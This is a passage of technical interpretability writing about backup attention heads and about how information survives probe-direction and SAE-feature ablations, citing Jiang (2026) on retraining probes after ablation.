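This score ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network and 50% for chance. Removing other sets of three heads instead, which did similar damage at similar depths, lowered the figure to 40%, so the backups are specific to the three original heads. For a block of neurons or features, one could remove the block, score the remaining units in the same way, and then test the block together with the highest-scoring units.

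Sometimes the information survives the ablation. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) studied experiments that train a probe, a simple classifier, to read a quantity from a layer's activations and then remove the direction the probe uses. In every case Jiang tested, a new probe trained on the altered activations recovered the original accuracy, so other directions still encoded the quantity. The size of the ablation's effect on the task therefore couldn't show whether the network needed the quantity.

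The same could happen if a researcher removed a block of SAE features, because other features, or the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct, may carry the same information. Training a new probe after the ablation would reveal this. Jiang removed one direction after another and compared the damage with that from removing random sets of the same number of directions. The comparison showed that most of the task performance depended on activations that had seemed irrelevant.
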